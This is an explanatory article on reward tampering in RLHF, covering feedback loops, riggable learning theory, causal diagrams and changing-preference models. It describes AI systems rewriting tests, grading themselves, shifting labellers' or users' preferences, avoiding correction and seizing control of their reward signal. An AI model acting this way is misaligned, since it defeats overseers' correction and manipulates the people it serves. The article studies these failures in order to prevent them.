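# Reward tampering equilibria: when an agent influences its own reward model

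## How a model comes to shape the reward model that scores it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training AI systems on people's judgements of their outputs. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces it to problems whose goals are hard to specify, and it became widely known through the release of ChatGPT. Most people can pick the better of two answers, even though nobody can write a formula for a helpful one. RLHF uses many such choices to train a reward model, a learned function that scores outputs. The system being trained, called the policy, assigns a probability to each possible output, such as a chatbot's reply. Training then adjusts the policy so that its outputs score higher.

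The policy usually writes the replies that human judges compare, so it affects what its own reward model learns. A tampering equilibrium is a pair of policy and reward model that further retraining doesn't change, and in which the reward model scores manipulation above honest work. The reward model can still be entirely accurate, because accuracy means predicting what the judges prefer, and the policy may have changed their preferences.

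### The first round

Lambert divides RLHF into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect comparisons and fit a reward model to them. Finally, the language model generates replies, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. Commercial language models now also go through other training stages, including one in which automatic checks, such as tests run on code, supply the reward.

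Suppose a homeowner asks a chatbot about a damp patch on the ceiling. The chatbot can give a careful reply, which names two possible causes and explains how to tell them apart, or a blunt reply, which names one cause and sounds certain. At the start it gives the careful reply nine times in ten. Labellers, who may be paid raters, users or other models, mark the reply they prefer in each pair they see, and the reward model is trained on their choices. The designers want careful replies, but the busy labellers choose the blunt reply in 80% of pairs that contain one of each.

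To turn choices into scores, developers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. It makes the probability that a labeller prefers reply A to reply B depend only on the gap between their scores, r(A) and r(B):

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

If replies A and B have equal scores, the formula gives A a 50 per cent chance of winning. A one-point lead raises that to 73 per cent, and a two-point lead to 88 per cent. Fitting a reward model reverses the calculation, inferring the gap in scores from the win rate. If blunt replies beat careful ones 80 per cent of the time, the reward model learns to score them ln 4, or about 1.39 points, higher. The labels record which reply won but not why, so the reward model cannot separate a reply's merits from whatever else the reply contained. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, treat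 this as a basic weakness of RLHF.

If training pursued the score alone, the policy could drift towards odd text that resembles nothing in the comparisons, where the reward model's scores mean little. Developers therefore subtract a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference policy, usually the one that training started from. The policy maximises

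average score − β × KL(policy, reference policy)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. This problem has an exact solution, which *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives: the best policy multiplies each reply's old probability by e^(score/β) and rescales so that the total is one. For the chatbot, with β at 1, the odds of a blunt reply go from 1:9 to 4:9, and it is blunt 31 per cent of the time. Halve β and the multiplier rises from 4 to 16, which makes it blunt 64 per cent of the time. The penalty limits how far the policy moves. It does nothing to correct the direction, which still comes from the reward model.

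Best-of-N sampling uses the same scores without training the policy further. The system draws N replies, scores them and delivers the highest-scoring one. If the reward model scores blunt replies above all others, a chatbot that is blunt one time in ten will deliver a blunt reply 34 per cent of the time when N is 4 and 81 per cent when N is 16.

### The second round

By the end of this round the reward model is out of date, because it learned from the replies of a mostly careful chatbot and now has to score a mostly blunt one. In longer training runs the mismatch can become severe. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) reproduces an example from Atari games in which researchers froze a finished reward model and trained a new agent against it. The agent's score from the reward model kept rising while its real game score collapsed.

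The common remedy is iterated RLHF, which repeats the whole procedure. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) sets it out as an algorithm. In each round, the latest policy writes two replies to every prompt, and the labeller marks the better one. The developers add the new comparisons to the old ones or replace the old ones with them, then fit a new reward model and train the policy against it. The trained policy writes the replies for the next round, so its behaviour determines the data used to fit the next reward model, which in turn determines how the policy behaves next.

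In the example with β at 0.5, the second round's labellers see a very different mix of pairs. When the chatbot was blunt one time in ten, 81 per cent of the pairs held two careful replies and 1 per cent held two blunt ones. Those shares are now 13 and 41 per cent. Although their instructions haven't changed, the labellers now spend much of their time deciding which of two blunt replies is better.

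This alone doesn't necessarily distort the reward model. When labellers compare a blunt reply with a careful one, they still choose the blunt one 80 per cent of the time, so the new reward model has the same gap of 1.39. But the policy may still keep changing. If developers use the latest policy as the new reference, the multiplier of 16 applies a second time and the chatbot is blunt 97 per cent of the time.

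Retraining the reward model can also reduce over-optimisation, in which the learned reward model's score rises without a matching rise in the labeller's own score. Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds with a language model of 410 million parameters, collecting comparisons on 1,000 instructions in each round. They used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human labellers. Over-optimisation tended to shrink from round to round as the learned reward models came closer to the labeller's standard. Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked far better than the alternatives. Most methods gained little after the third round, and a small amount of over-optimisation remained after the fourth with every method they tried. The labeller was a fixed program, so the policy's outputs could not change its standards. The result therefore applies to a loop in which the policy influences the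 data but not the labeller.

Human labellers' standards, by contrast, can change. Suppose that a few weeks of reading confident diagnoses leads labellers to expect confidence, and that blunt replies now win 90 comparisons in 100. The next reward model learns a gap of ln 9, about 2.20, and with β at 0.5 the multiplier on blunt replies rises from 16 to 81. The reward model has correctly measured the labellers' standards, but the chatbot had already shifted those standards.

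### Four routes of influence

A policy can influence its reward model through what it shows labellers. For example, a travel assistant's well-researched itineraries might all include the same hotel chain, while its careless ones do not. If labellers pick the well-researched itineraries, the reward model learns to favour the chain along with the research. Hahm and colleagues named this pattern "alignment tampering". A policy can also produce work that labellers cannot check. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) describes a system whose replies are too difficult for people to understand and judge, so their feedback is no longer informative.

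A second way is to change the labellers' judgement, as in the shift from 80 to 90 above. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2019) gives an example, marked "possibly real", of a social network that optimises for "likes" and gradually lowers its users' intellectual standards until they like what it serves them. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a personal assistant that gets its user dependent on addictive games. The dependent user's preferences are easier to predict and therefore to satisfy, so the assistant's ratings go up.

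The policy can also be the labeller. Human judgements are expensive, so some developers have a language model compare responses instead. If a shop uses one copy of a model to write its customer-service replies and another copy to grade them, the grader will tend to miss the mistakes that the writer tends to make. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that as a policy and its evaluator adapt to each other, they often settle on shared blind spots instead of removing them. Everitt and Hutter imagine a starker case, in which a city hands its management to an AI that learns from residents' votes on a website. The AI discovers that it can cast votes itself, and soon it approves all its own actions, including its voting.

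Finally, the policy can alter the code or files that compute the reward. A programming assistant whose reward depends on passing tests can rewrite the tests. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) lists several versions of this among models trained with reinforcement learning, such as overwriting tests, patching the scoring function and ending a program early so that it appears to pass. Kumar and colleagues describe an AI that runs a trading firm and makes subtle changes to the function that calculates the firm's profit. Many of the firm's assets are hard to value, so the owners learn what they are worth only when they try to sell them. Such tampering usually bypasses the reward model, and shapes it only if the altered files include the stored comparisons it is trained on or the code that trains it.

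Developers can defend against this last route with ordinary computer security, by keeping the scoring code on machines that the policy cannot reach. The routes that run through people are harder to close. Kumar and colleagues point out that tampering is easier to avoid when the task is to move inanimate objects than when it requires talking to the supervisor. A chatbot's task is talking to people, and its replies are both the work and the evidence people use to judge it. Freezing the policy while the comparisons come in does not help much either. Training on data collected beforehand limits the opportunities for influence, but as Kumar and colleagues observe, real deployments are likely to alternate between acting, collecting data and learning, and the influence then returns with each new batch.

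### Reward hacking, reward tampering and feedback tampering

Researchers were already writing about "reward hacking" in 2016, and the terms for tampering followed in 2018 and 2019. Leike and colleagues used "reward hacking" as the umbrella term for an agent that gets more reward than intended by exploiting loopholes in the process that determines the reward. They included both "reward gaming", in which the agent exploits a mistake in the reward function, and "reward tampering", in which the agent interferes with the process that computes the reward. They credited the term "reward tampering" to Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*. A more accurate reward model reduces gaming, but tampering calls for protecting the software, the hardware and the feedback used to train the reward model.

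In their 2019 paper, Everitt and Hutter kept this division and classified tampering by its target. An agent may tamper with the reward function itself, with the feedback that trains it, or with the reward function's input, for example by gluing a picture in front of a camera so that a task looks finished.

Much later writing uses "reward hacking" for what Leike and colleagues called gaming, and this section uses that narrower sense from here on. Reward hacking means that a policy gets a high score by exploiting errors in a reward function without changing the function. Reward tampering means that it gets a high score by changing the process that produces the reward. Feedback tampering is reward tampering that works through the data or the labellers from which a reward model learns, and it covers the first three routes above. The blunt chatbot is at first reward hacking, since it scores well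 by exploiting a preference that the labellers already had. It is feedback tampering once its replies begin to change that preference.

The boundary between acceptable influence and tampering is not always easy to find. Every policy in iterated RLHF influences its reward model's data because it generates them, and the designers want it to. Everitt and Hutter define tampering with a reward function relative to conditions that the designers set in advance, such as a rule that the agent must not avoid the user who would correct it. Without those conditions, we cannot determine from a mathematical description of the environment whether an agent has tampered. Similarly, someone has to decide which kinds of influence on feedback are acceptable before anyone can count the unacceptable ones.

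Later authors use the terms differently. *AI Alignment* treats reward tampering as a special case of reward hacking, in line with the 2018 scheme. Wang and colleagues first list reward tampering among terms synonymous with or closely related to reward hacking, then give it as one example of the last of their four levels of hacking. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) equates reward hacking with "specification gaming" and separates flawed rewards from flawed environments, though it calls the boundary "necessarily fuzzy". *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) applies "reward hacking" to several mechanisms, from exploiting a learned reward to manipulating the environment in which code runs, and includes the rewritten tests in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*. A published rate of "reward hacking" may therefore include agents that padded their answers, agents that edited their own tests, or both.

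### Influence without intention

A policy can change its reward model without aiming to. The blunt chatbot's replies are about damp ceilings, but training made the high-scoring replies more frequent, so labellers read more of them and their standards changed. Theoretical papers refer to an agent's "incentive" to tamper, but Everitt and Hutter mean only that an agent has an incentive for something if that thing contributes to its objective. The agent doesn't need a plan or any representation of the labellers.

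Hahm and colleagues trained a language model so that its better replies tended to contain the word "AI", then put it through RLHF with a second language model as the labeller. The word spread to nearly every reply. Yet when the researchers showed the labeller pairs of replies with similar content that differed mainly in that word, it usually preferred the reply without it. The researchers had planted the link between the word and quality, so the experiment does not measure how often such links arise on their own. It does show that the RLHF loop can strengthen such a link even when the labeller does not favour the feature that spreads.

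Tampering can also begin by accident, when an exploring agent takes an action that happens to disturb its feedback. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principled way to distinguish an agent that actively tampers from one that merely fails to maintain its feedback mechanism. They recommend measuring how far the feedback is from its true value and how well the agent does the intended task, then comparing both with a baseline agent's results.

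## Theory: agents that gain by steering what they learn to want

An agent that can predict how its actions will affect its future reward function can take those effects into account when choosing what to do. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) analysed this case mathematically in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*. Their agent learns its reward function and pursues it at the same time, over a single lifetime. Developers usually separate the two processes, collecting feedback first and optimising afterwards. When the processes overlap, the agent can also optimise the feedback people give it.

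### Learning as a function of history

In the model, the agent takes a fixed number of actions and receives an observation after each. The complete record of actions and observations is a history, h. A reward function R assigns a number to every complete history. A reward-learning process, written P(R | h), gives the probability of each candidate reward function after history h. Fitting a reward model is one example, in which the history contains the policy's replies and the labellers' choices, and the process returns the fitted reward model.

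The agent doesn't know which environment it is in. An environment, μ, sets the chance of each observation after each action, and the agent starts with a prior, which gives every possible environment a probability. The prior and the agent's policy, π, together determine how likely each history is. The value of the policy is then

V(π) = Σ_h P(h | π) × Σ_R P(R | h) × R(h)

V is an average over all histories, where each history counts for the average score it receives from the reward functions that the agent might learn from it. The history h is therefore both the conduct being scored and the evidence that determines how to score it. An agent can raise V by doing well under a given reward function or by producing a history that leads it to learn one that gives higher scores, and the formula does not favour the first method over the second.

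Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process uninfluenceable if its conclusion depends only on the environment. Formally, there must be a rule P(R | μ) that assigns reward functions to environments, such that

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

The agent's history then matters only as evidence about which environment it is in.

A weaker condition is that the process be unriggable, meaning that the agent's choice of policy does not change the expected reward function. This function is the average of the candidates, weighted by their probabilities. A process that fails this condition is riggable.

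If the damp-ceiling chatbot's labellers never change their standards, the reward model should end up with the same gap in scores however many blunt replies the chatbot shows them. But if reading blunt replies changes their standards, the expected gap depends on what the chatbot writes, so the process is riggable.

### A child asks a parent

In the paper's running example, a child choosing between banking and medicine lets a parent decide. The banker reward function gives a reward of 10 and the doctor reward function gives 1, because banking is the easier career to do well in. The child's only action is to ask either the mother or the father, and the child treats the answer as final. The learning rule stays the same, but whether it is riggable depends on the child's prior about what the parents will say.

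Suppose the parents always agree, and are equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor". The process is then uninfluenceable, because the parents' shared opinion is a fact about the world and asking either of them reveals it.

Now suppose that each parent's answer is an independent coin toss. Whichever parent the child asks, each career has an even chance, so the expected reward function is half banker and half doctor. That makes the process unriggable, but the child can still influence it. In a world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child becomes certain of the banker reward function by asking the mother and of the doctor function by asking the father. The probability of the banker function therefore depends on whom the child asks, not only on the world.

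Finally, suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". Asking the mother is worth 10 and asking the father is worth 1, so the child asks the mother. The process is riggable, and the child learns nothing because it already knew both answers. Yet its career matches its instructions exactly, so comparing the two would reveal no error. In the same way, checking a reward model against its labellers reveals no error in a tampering equilibrium.

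### What a rigging agent gives up

Armstrong and colleagues then add a penalty of 1 for asking the mother, which applies under both reward functions.

| | Score under the banker function | Score under the doctor function |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 |

Asking the father is now better by 1 in both columns. The child still asks the mother, because that leads to the banker function and a score of 9, while asking the father leads to the doctor function and a score of 1. The paper calls this "sacrificing reward with certainty", meaning that the agent chooses an action that is worse than an available alternative under every reward function it might learn.

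An agent that maximises V with an unriggable learning process never chooses a policy if another is sure to do better under every candidate reward function. Its expected reward function is the same whatever it does, so the other policy would also do better under the candidates' average, and the agent would have chosen it.

Riggable processes have no such protection. The paper proves that a process is riggable if and only if some relabelling of its reward functions makes the best policy sacrifice reward with certainty. Relabelling replaces each candidate function with another, preserving averages and leaving the rest of the learning rule unchanged. The proof takes the last point in a history at which two actions, *a* and *b*, lead to different expected reward functions, and assigns new rewards so that *b* always gives exactly 1 more than *a*. The function the agent expects to learn after *a*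 gives 1 for *a* and 2 for *b*. The function it expects to learn after *b* gives −1 for *a* and 0 for *b*. The agent gets 1 by taking *a* and 0 by taking *b*, so it takes *a*.

The theorem guarantees only that some set of payoffs produces the sacrifice. The payoffs in a particular riggable system may be harmless, but if they change, the system's designers can't rely on the learning rule to prevent the sacrifice.

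Unriggable processes can still go badly wrong. In one example, an agent is about to play chess. A coin toss decides whether it plays white or black, and it receives the reward function that rewards a win for that side. Before the toss, the agent may take an action that swaps the two reward functions but not the sides. With or without the swap, it has an even chance of receiving each function, so the process is unriggable. But if the agent makes the swap, it is rewarded when its opponent wins. Losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent makes the swap and deliberately loses.

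Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable. Whatever an agent does, the average of its possible later beliefs about the environment must equal its present belief. If the reward function depends only on the environment, the agent's actions therefore can't change the expected reward function either.

Conversely, for any unriggable process, Armstrong and colleagues construct an uninfluenceable one with the same expected reward function after every history, and therefore the same best policy. To do this, they describe each possible world more finely, as a complete list of what the agent would observe after every possible sequence of actions, and attach a reward function to each list.

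In the coin-toss parents example, the construction starts from the equal average of the banker and doctor reward functions. It adds (banker − doctor)/2 for each parent who would say "banker" and subtracts the same amount for each who would say "doctor". If both would say "banker", the result is 1.5 × banker − 0.5 × doctor. If they would disagree, the result is still the equal average. A child who hears "banker" from the mother doesn't know whether the father would agree, and the average over the two cases is the banker function. The father's answer cancels out because, in an unriggable process, the possible shifts after any action average to zero.

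Even under the matching uninfluenceable process, the chess agent would lose on purpose, because the best policy is the same. It would do so in pursuit of reward functions that nobody intended. Designers who want to rule out manipulation need a process that is uninfluenceable with respect to the facts they care about, such as what the parents really think.

### The parents on a grid

The researchers also trained agents on a version of the parent example on a four-by-three grid. Money lies one step north of the agent's starting square and a stethoscope one step south. The father is one step west and the mother two steps east. Reaching the money gives a reward of 10 under the banker function, reaching the stethoscope gives 1 under the doctor function, and each turn subtracts 0.1. The first parent the agent visits determines which function applies. Until then, the agent treats the two functions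 as equally likely.

The agents learned by Q-learning, a method that estimates by trial and error how much reward each action eventually brings. The researchers ran each setup 1,000 times. For comparison, they also trained an agent whose reward function was whatever the mother would say if asked. They treated her answer as correct throughout.

| What the agent knows about the parents | What the standard agent does | Its score by its own reckoning | Its score by the mother's answer | Comparison agent's score |
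|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say banker, father doctor | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each answer is an independent coin toss | Asks the father, then acts on his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| They agree, and either answer is equally likely | Asks the father, then acts on his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

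When the parents will disagree, the standard agent knows what the mother will say but still walks over to ask her, because its learning rule counts only answers it has heard. The comparison agent goes straight to the money, which saves four turns.

When both parents would say "doctor", the standard agent does better by asking neither. Half of its reward function then still rewards money, so it gets half of 10, minus 0.1, or 4.9. Judged by the answer the mother would have given, the money is worthless and the agent gets only the penalty for one turn.

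With the coin-toss parents, the standard agent picks the father because he is closer. Half the time the mother would have disagreed with him, and the agent then scores −0.3 when judged by her answer, which lowers its average from 5.2 to 2.45. That result depends on the researchers' choice of the mother as the authority, and the standard agent would have been right if they had chosen the father. The two riggable cases are stronger evidence, because the agent either wastes steps on a question it can already answer or avoids a question both parents would answer the same way.

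### Asking what the feedback would have been

The comparison agent illustrates a repair that works for any learning process. Designers choose a default policy, which in the grid is to walk east to the mother. The agent then pursues the reward function that the process would have produced if the agent had followed the default:

P(R | μ) = Σ_h P(h | default policy, μ) × P(R | h)

The agent's real actions don't appear in this formula, so they can help the agent find out the result but can't affect it.

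Armstrong and colleagues explain the idea with an envelope. An agent that must maximise whatever reward someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago can't rig that reward. If it must maximise whatever reward the envelope will contain an hour from now, it can write its own. But if it must maximise the reward the envelope would have contained had nobody switched the agent on, it again can't rig the reward. It can still put a note in the envelope, but it learns nothing from the note about what would otherwise have been there.

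The paper also gives an algebraic method for making a process unriggable. After each action, the method adds a correction to the reward function that cancels any shift in the expected reward function. This can produce odd combinations, such as one and a half times one reward function minus half of another, and it does not protect against the chess agent's trick.

Counterfactual learning has its own drawback. Armstrong and colleagues expect that almost any learning process people can modify while it runs will be riggable, so to avoid rigging, designers have to settle a great deal beforehand, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". Yet iterated RLHF is useful partly because people can revise their judgements when they see new behaviour. Preventing the agent from influencing its reward function at all would also prevent some of those revisions.

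### Following the arrows

Everitt and Hutter, joined by Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna in a 2021 version of their paper, draw causal influence diagrams to find where the influence enters a particular design. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for its rewards and circles for everything else. Solid arrows show what affects what, and dotted arrows show what the agent knows when it decides.

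In the diagram, an agent can have an incentive to influence something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from a decision to a reward. Such a path doesn't guarantee an incentive, because an arrow means only that one thing can affect another.

Their example is a grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds towards a goal area. The designers want diamonds there, but the initial reward function pays for rocks by mistake. Two settings, each either +1 or −1, determine the reward:

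reward = (diamond setting × diamonds in goal area) + (rock setting × rocks in goal area)

The settings sit on squares of the grid, and the agent flips one by stepping on it. If the agent passes the user, the user sets diamonds to +1 and rocks to −1. The agent can therefore affect its reward by moving objects, as the designers intend, or by changing the settings. A standard reinforcement learning agent that plays optimally does both, switching each setting to +1 and collecting everything.

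One way to cut the second path is to have the agent evaluate possible futures with its current reward function. Everitt and Hutter trace this idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2007 work on programs that can rewrite themselves. Changing the future reward function then no longer adds to the score, because the current one does the scoring. But the future reward function will still guide the agent's later actions, and the design has to account for that.

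An agent that takes this into account has a reason to protect its present reward function, so that its later actions keep serving it. On the grid, it avoids the user and gathers rocks. Such behavior protects a good reward function from accidents, but it makes the designers' initial mistake permanent.

The alternative agent plans as if its reward function will never change, so it has no reason to avoid the user or touch the settings, and on the grid it ends up gathering diamonds. It accepts correction without trying to bring it about or preparing for it. For example, it may push rocks into the goal area for a while, then push them out after the user steps in. The choice of algorithm may determine which kind of agent developers get. Everitt and Hutter cite analyses suggesting that Q-learning tends to ignore future changes to the reward function, while some variants of SARSA, a related method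 that learns from the actions the agent actually takes, tend to take them into account.

Another approach treats the user's intended reward as a hidden fact and the user's corrections as evidence about it. Everitt and Hutter call this direct learning. Such an agent has an incentive to seek correction, and on the grid it visits the user as soon as it can. However, the designers have to tell it how likely each correction would be under each possible intention. The agent can't learn this from experience, because it never observes the intended reward. If the designers get it wrong, the agent may dismiss a valid correction as uninformative. It may also collect evidence in ways nobody wants, such as forcefully interrogating the user.

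Everitt and Hutter's counterfactual agent uses Armstrong and colleagues' repair. It predicts that the user would have corrected the settings if it had followed a default policy of walking to the user and staying there, so it gathers diamonds. The agent must reliably predict what the user would have done, but it doesn't need a theory of how intentions produce corrections. However, it may ignore corrections that would not have come up under the default policy, which could include a user's objection to something the agent has just done.

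Everitt and Hutter call learning uninfluenceable if its expected output is the same whatever the agent does. Armstrong and colleagues call that condition unriggable, and the chess agent would meet it. They reserve "uninfluenceable" for a stricter condition, which direct and counterfactual learning both meet. To keep an agent that learns in either way open to correction, Everitt and Hutter suggest that it plan as if its learning process will never change. It then has no reason to resist a user who replaces that process with a simpler one.

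All these results assume that the reward function is private, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others can read an agent's goals, the agent may gain by changing them, for example to convince others that it will cooperate. The diagrams also treat the user's intended reward as fixed and describe an agent that learns while it is in use. Everitt and Hutter expect many of the results to carry over to training in separate phases, but leave the details to later work. Ordinary iterated RLHF is closer to training in separate phases, and within a round the policy gets no reward for steering the next reward model.

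### Whether an agent would pursue reward itself

These models assume an agent that maximises reward and knows what its reward depends on. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) consider an advanced agent that has to infer this from its observations. They argue that it could never rule out that the reward signal itself was the goal. If a large reward means that people are satisfied, the agent may infer that sending the reward satisfied them.

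The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* explains the argument with a magic box that displays how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as reward. The agent's past rewards fit two hypotheses equally well. Reward could equal the number on the box or the number the camera sees. To find out which is right, the agent can put a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. Its reward will match the paper, which refutes the box hypothesis. From then on, the agent's best plan is to control what the camera sees and to use as much energy as it can get to protect that arrangement from everyone.

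In an interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen lists the conditions the argument needs. The agent must form hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would, and must plan rationally enough to see the value of testing them. It must not start with a strong bias towards the box hypothesis. It must also lose little by running the tests and have a way to gain lasting control. Cohen thinks the argument would not apply to a chess program, because "I get reward for winning" is far simpler than any theory about a computer on Earth that evaluates chess games. The planning condition is also avoidable, since Cohen has designed an agent that violates it.

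Labelling some rewards as mistakes would not obviously help. If people pressed a button to mark the number on the paper as invalid, the agent could adopt the hypothesis that reward equals what the camera sees whenever nobody presses the button. Everitt and Hutter discuss a different defence against such tampering with inputs, which Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012. His defence bases the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its raw observations, so an agent that knows about the paper gains nothing from it. But someone must first write a reward function that interprets those beliefs correctly, whereas Cohen and colleagues' agent has only a stream of numbers to learn from.

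Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, rejected the premise that training produces agents of this kind. Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that reward strengthens whatever computations came before it, and that the trained policy need not value reward itself. For example, if a robot is rewarded each time it puts rubbish in a bin, training strengthens its habits of spotting rubbish and picking it up. If it later discovers a button that delivers reward, it will judge whether to press it by its existing motives, which concern rubbish. Those motives give it reason not to, because pressing the button puts no rubbish away and would train the robot to press buttons instead. Turner accepts that AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a reward-maximising agent, would seize control of its reward, but denies that real training methods approach that ideal.

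Cohen and Turner also disagree about what selection produces. Turner points out that evolution selected humans for genetic fitness without making fitness their aim. Cohen replies in the interview that evolution is slow and acts only on lives actually lived. A good training algorithm discards low-scoring policies faster, and can use a model of the world to test policies in situations that have never occurred. For example, evolution has had no time to adapt people to sperm banks, but an algorithm with such a model could prepare a policy for them in advance.

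*When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum post about Turner's essay, cites the pseudonymous writer gwern's further objection that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Turner's original argument mainly concerned methods that adjust a policy directly, without a model of the world. In 2025 Turner withdrew one supporting argument, that a policy could not come to seek reward early in training because it would not yet know what reward was. Language models have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen thoughts about it from the start. Turner still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce a policy that mainly seeks reward.

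If Turner is right, Cohen and colleagues' conclusion is weakened most, because it requires an agent that pursues whatever it believes its reward is. Armstrong and colleagues' definitions are unaffected, because whether a process is riggable depends on the learning rule and the possible environments, not on the policy's motives. Repeated retraining can also settle into a bad state without a reward-seeking agent.

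The predictions about sacrifice and avoided questions fall in between, because they assume an agent that maximises V. The grid agents did maximise V, but they can hardly be said to have wanted reward. They were tables of estimates for 36 situations, and they learned by trial and error to avoid the parents because doing so scored higher. Turner's account allows for this. The essay advises keeping the reward button away from an AI that might press it by chance early in training, since the reward would reinforce pressing it. So an agent can still learn to tamper if training gives it the opportunity and rewards it for doing so. Turner's argument counts against assuming that, if tampering would increase reward, a capable policy will seek it out without ever having gained from it.

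An agent doesn't have to seek reward to resist correction either. The grid agent avoids the user because it judges the future by its present goal, and an agent whose goal is to put rubbish away could reason the same way. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes another possible motive, in which a policy aims to be selected for deployment, even if that means getting less reward. Such a policy could have a reason to influence the judgements that decide which policy gets deployed.

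## Theory: when the person's own preferences change

In the career example, the child can choose which parent to ask, but asking doesn't change what either parent thinks. Uninfluenceable learning needs a fixed fact to learn about, such as the parents' opinions. But a person's preferences may change, and the agent may be one cause.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) describes a user, Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up eating badly and is truly satisfied. The assistant is right about what she wants now, but she might have been horrified by this outcome when she made the request.

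### A reward function for each state of mind

Carroll and colleagues model such cases with Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Processes, or DR-MDPs. An ordinary Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, has a single reward function. A DR-MDP has a family of them, and consists of five parts:

⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

S is the set of possible states of the outside world, A is the set of actions open to the agent, and Θ is the set of cognitive states the person can be in. A cognitive state, θ, covers everything about the person that affects how they judge the agent's actions, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ. T gives the probability of the next world state and the next θ, given the current ones and the agent's action. An action can therefore change both the world and how the person judges the agent's actions.

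Carroll and colleagues define R_θ as the reward that a state-of-the-art reward-learning method would infer from the person in state θ. It can include passing moods and biases, so it may differ from the person's true welfare.

In the main example, an AI system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, Bob is a conspiracy theorist at the next step; otherwise, he returns to his natural state.

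| | Natural Bob's score | Converted Bob's score |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | −100 |
| Show conspiracy theories | −100 | 100 |

Natural Bob never wants the system to show him conspiracy theories, even if he became a believer, while converted Bob always wants to see them, even if he stopped believing. No policy is best under both reward functions, a situation that Carroll and colleagues call normatively ambiguous.

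Suppose Bob starts in his natural state, the interaction lasts three steps, and Bob scores each step by the preferences he has at that step. Doing nothing earns 10 + 10 + 10 = 30. Showing him conspiracy theories at every step earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so an agent that maximises this total converts him. Converting him would earn −300 if Bob scored all three steps by his original preferences, and 300 if he scored them by the preferences he ends up with.

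### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ mainly in whose judgement counts. They apply these objectives to Derek, a character adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit's work. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. His AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then dislike being a poet.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | What the best policy does to natural Bob | What it does to Derek |
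|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | Converts him, given three steps or more | Leaves him alone |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Converts him | Encourages him until the last step |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have been without the AI | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet |
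| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, with no influence on their cognitive state allowed | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet |
| Privileged reward | The person in one state that the designers choose | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | The person in every state they could reach | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

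An agent that maximises real-time reward has an incentive to move people into states in which they give high scores. Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning come close to this objective, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. The objective can favour influence even when the person rejects it in every state. Suppose someone scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0 before being influenced, and inaction at 25 and influence at 20 afterwards. Inaction scores 5 points higher in both states. Yet over three steps, constant inaction earns 15, while influencing twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. As in the example of the child, where the agent gives up reward to ask the mother, the agent gains by changing the reward function, even though every candidate function scores that choice lower. Adding the scores also assumes that a point is worth the same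 in both states of mind, which is contested.

Final reward gives the agent still more freedom, because it ignores all earlier objections. Converting Bob earns a higher reward even in a single step, 100 compared with 10. Carroll and colleagues liken standard RLHF to this objective, because labellers judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them. The match is loose, because RLHF looks more like myopic reward if we count a whole reply as one step, instead of each word or part of a word.

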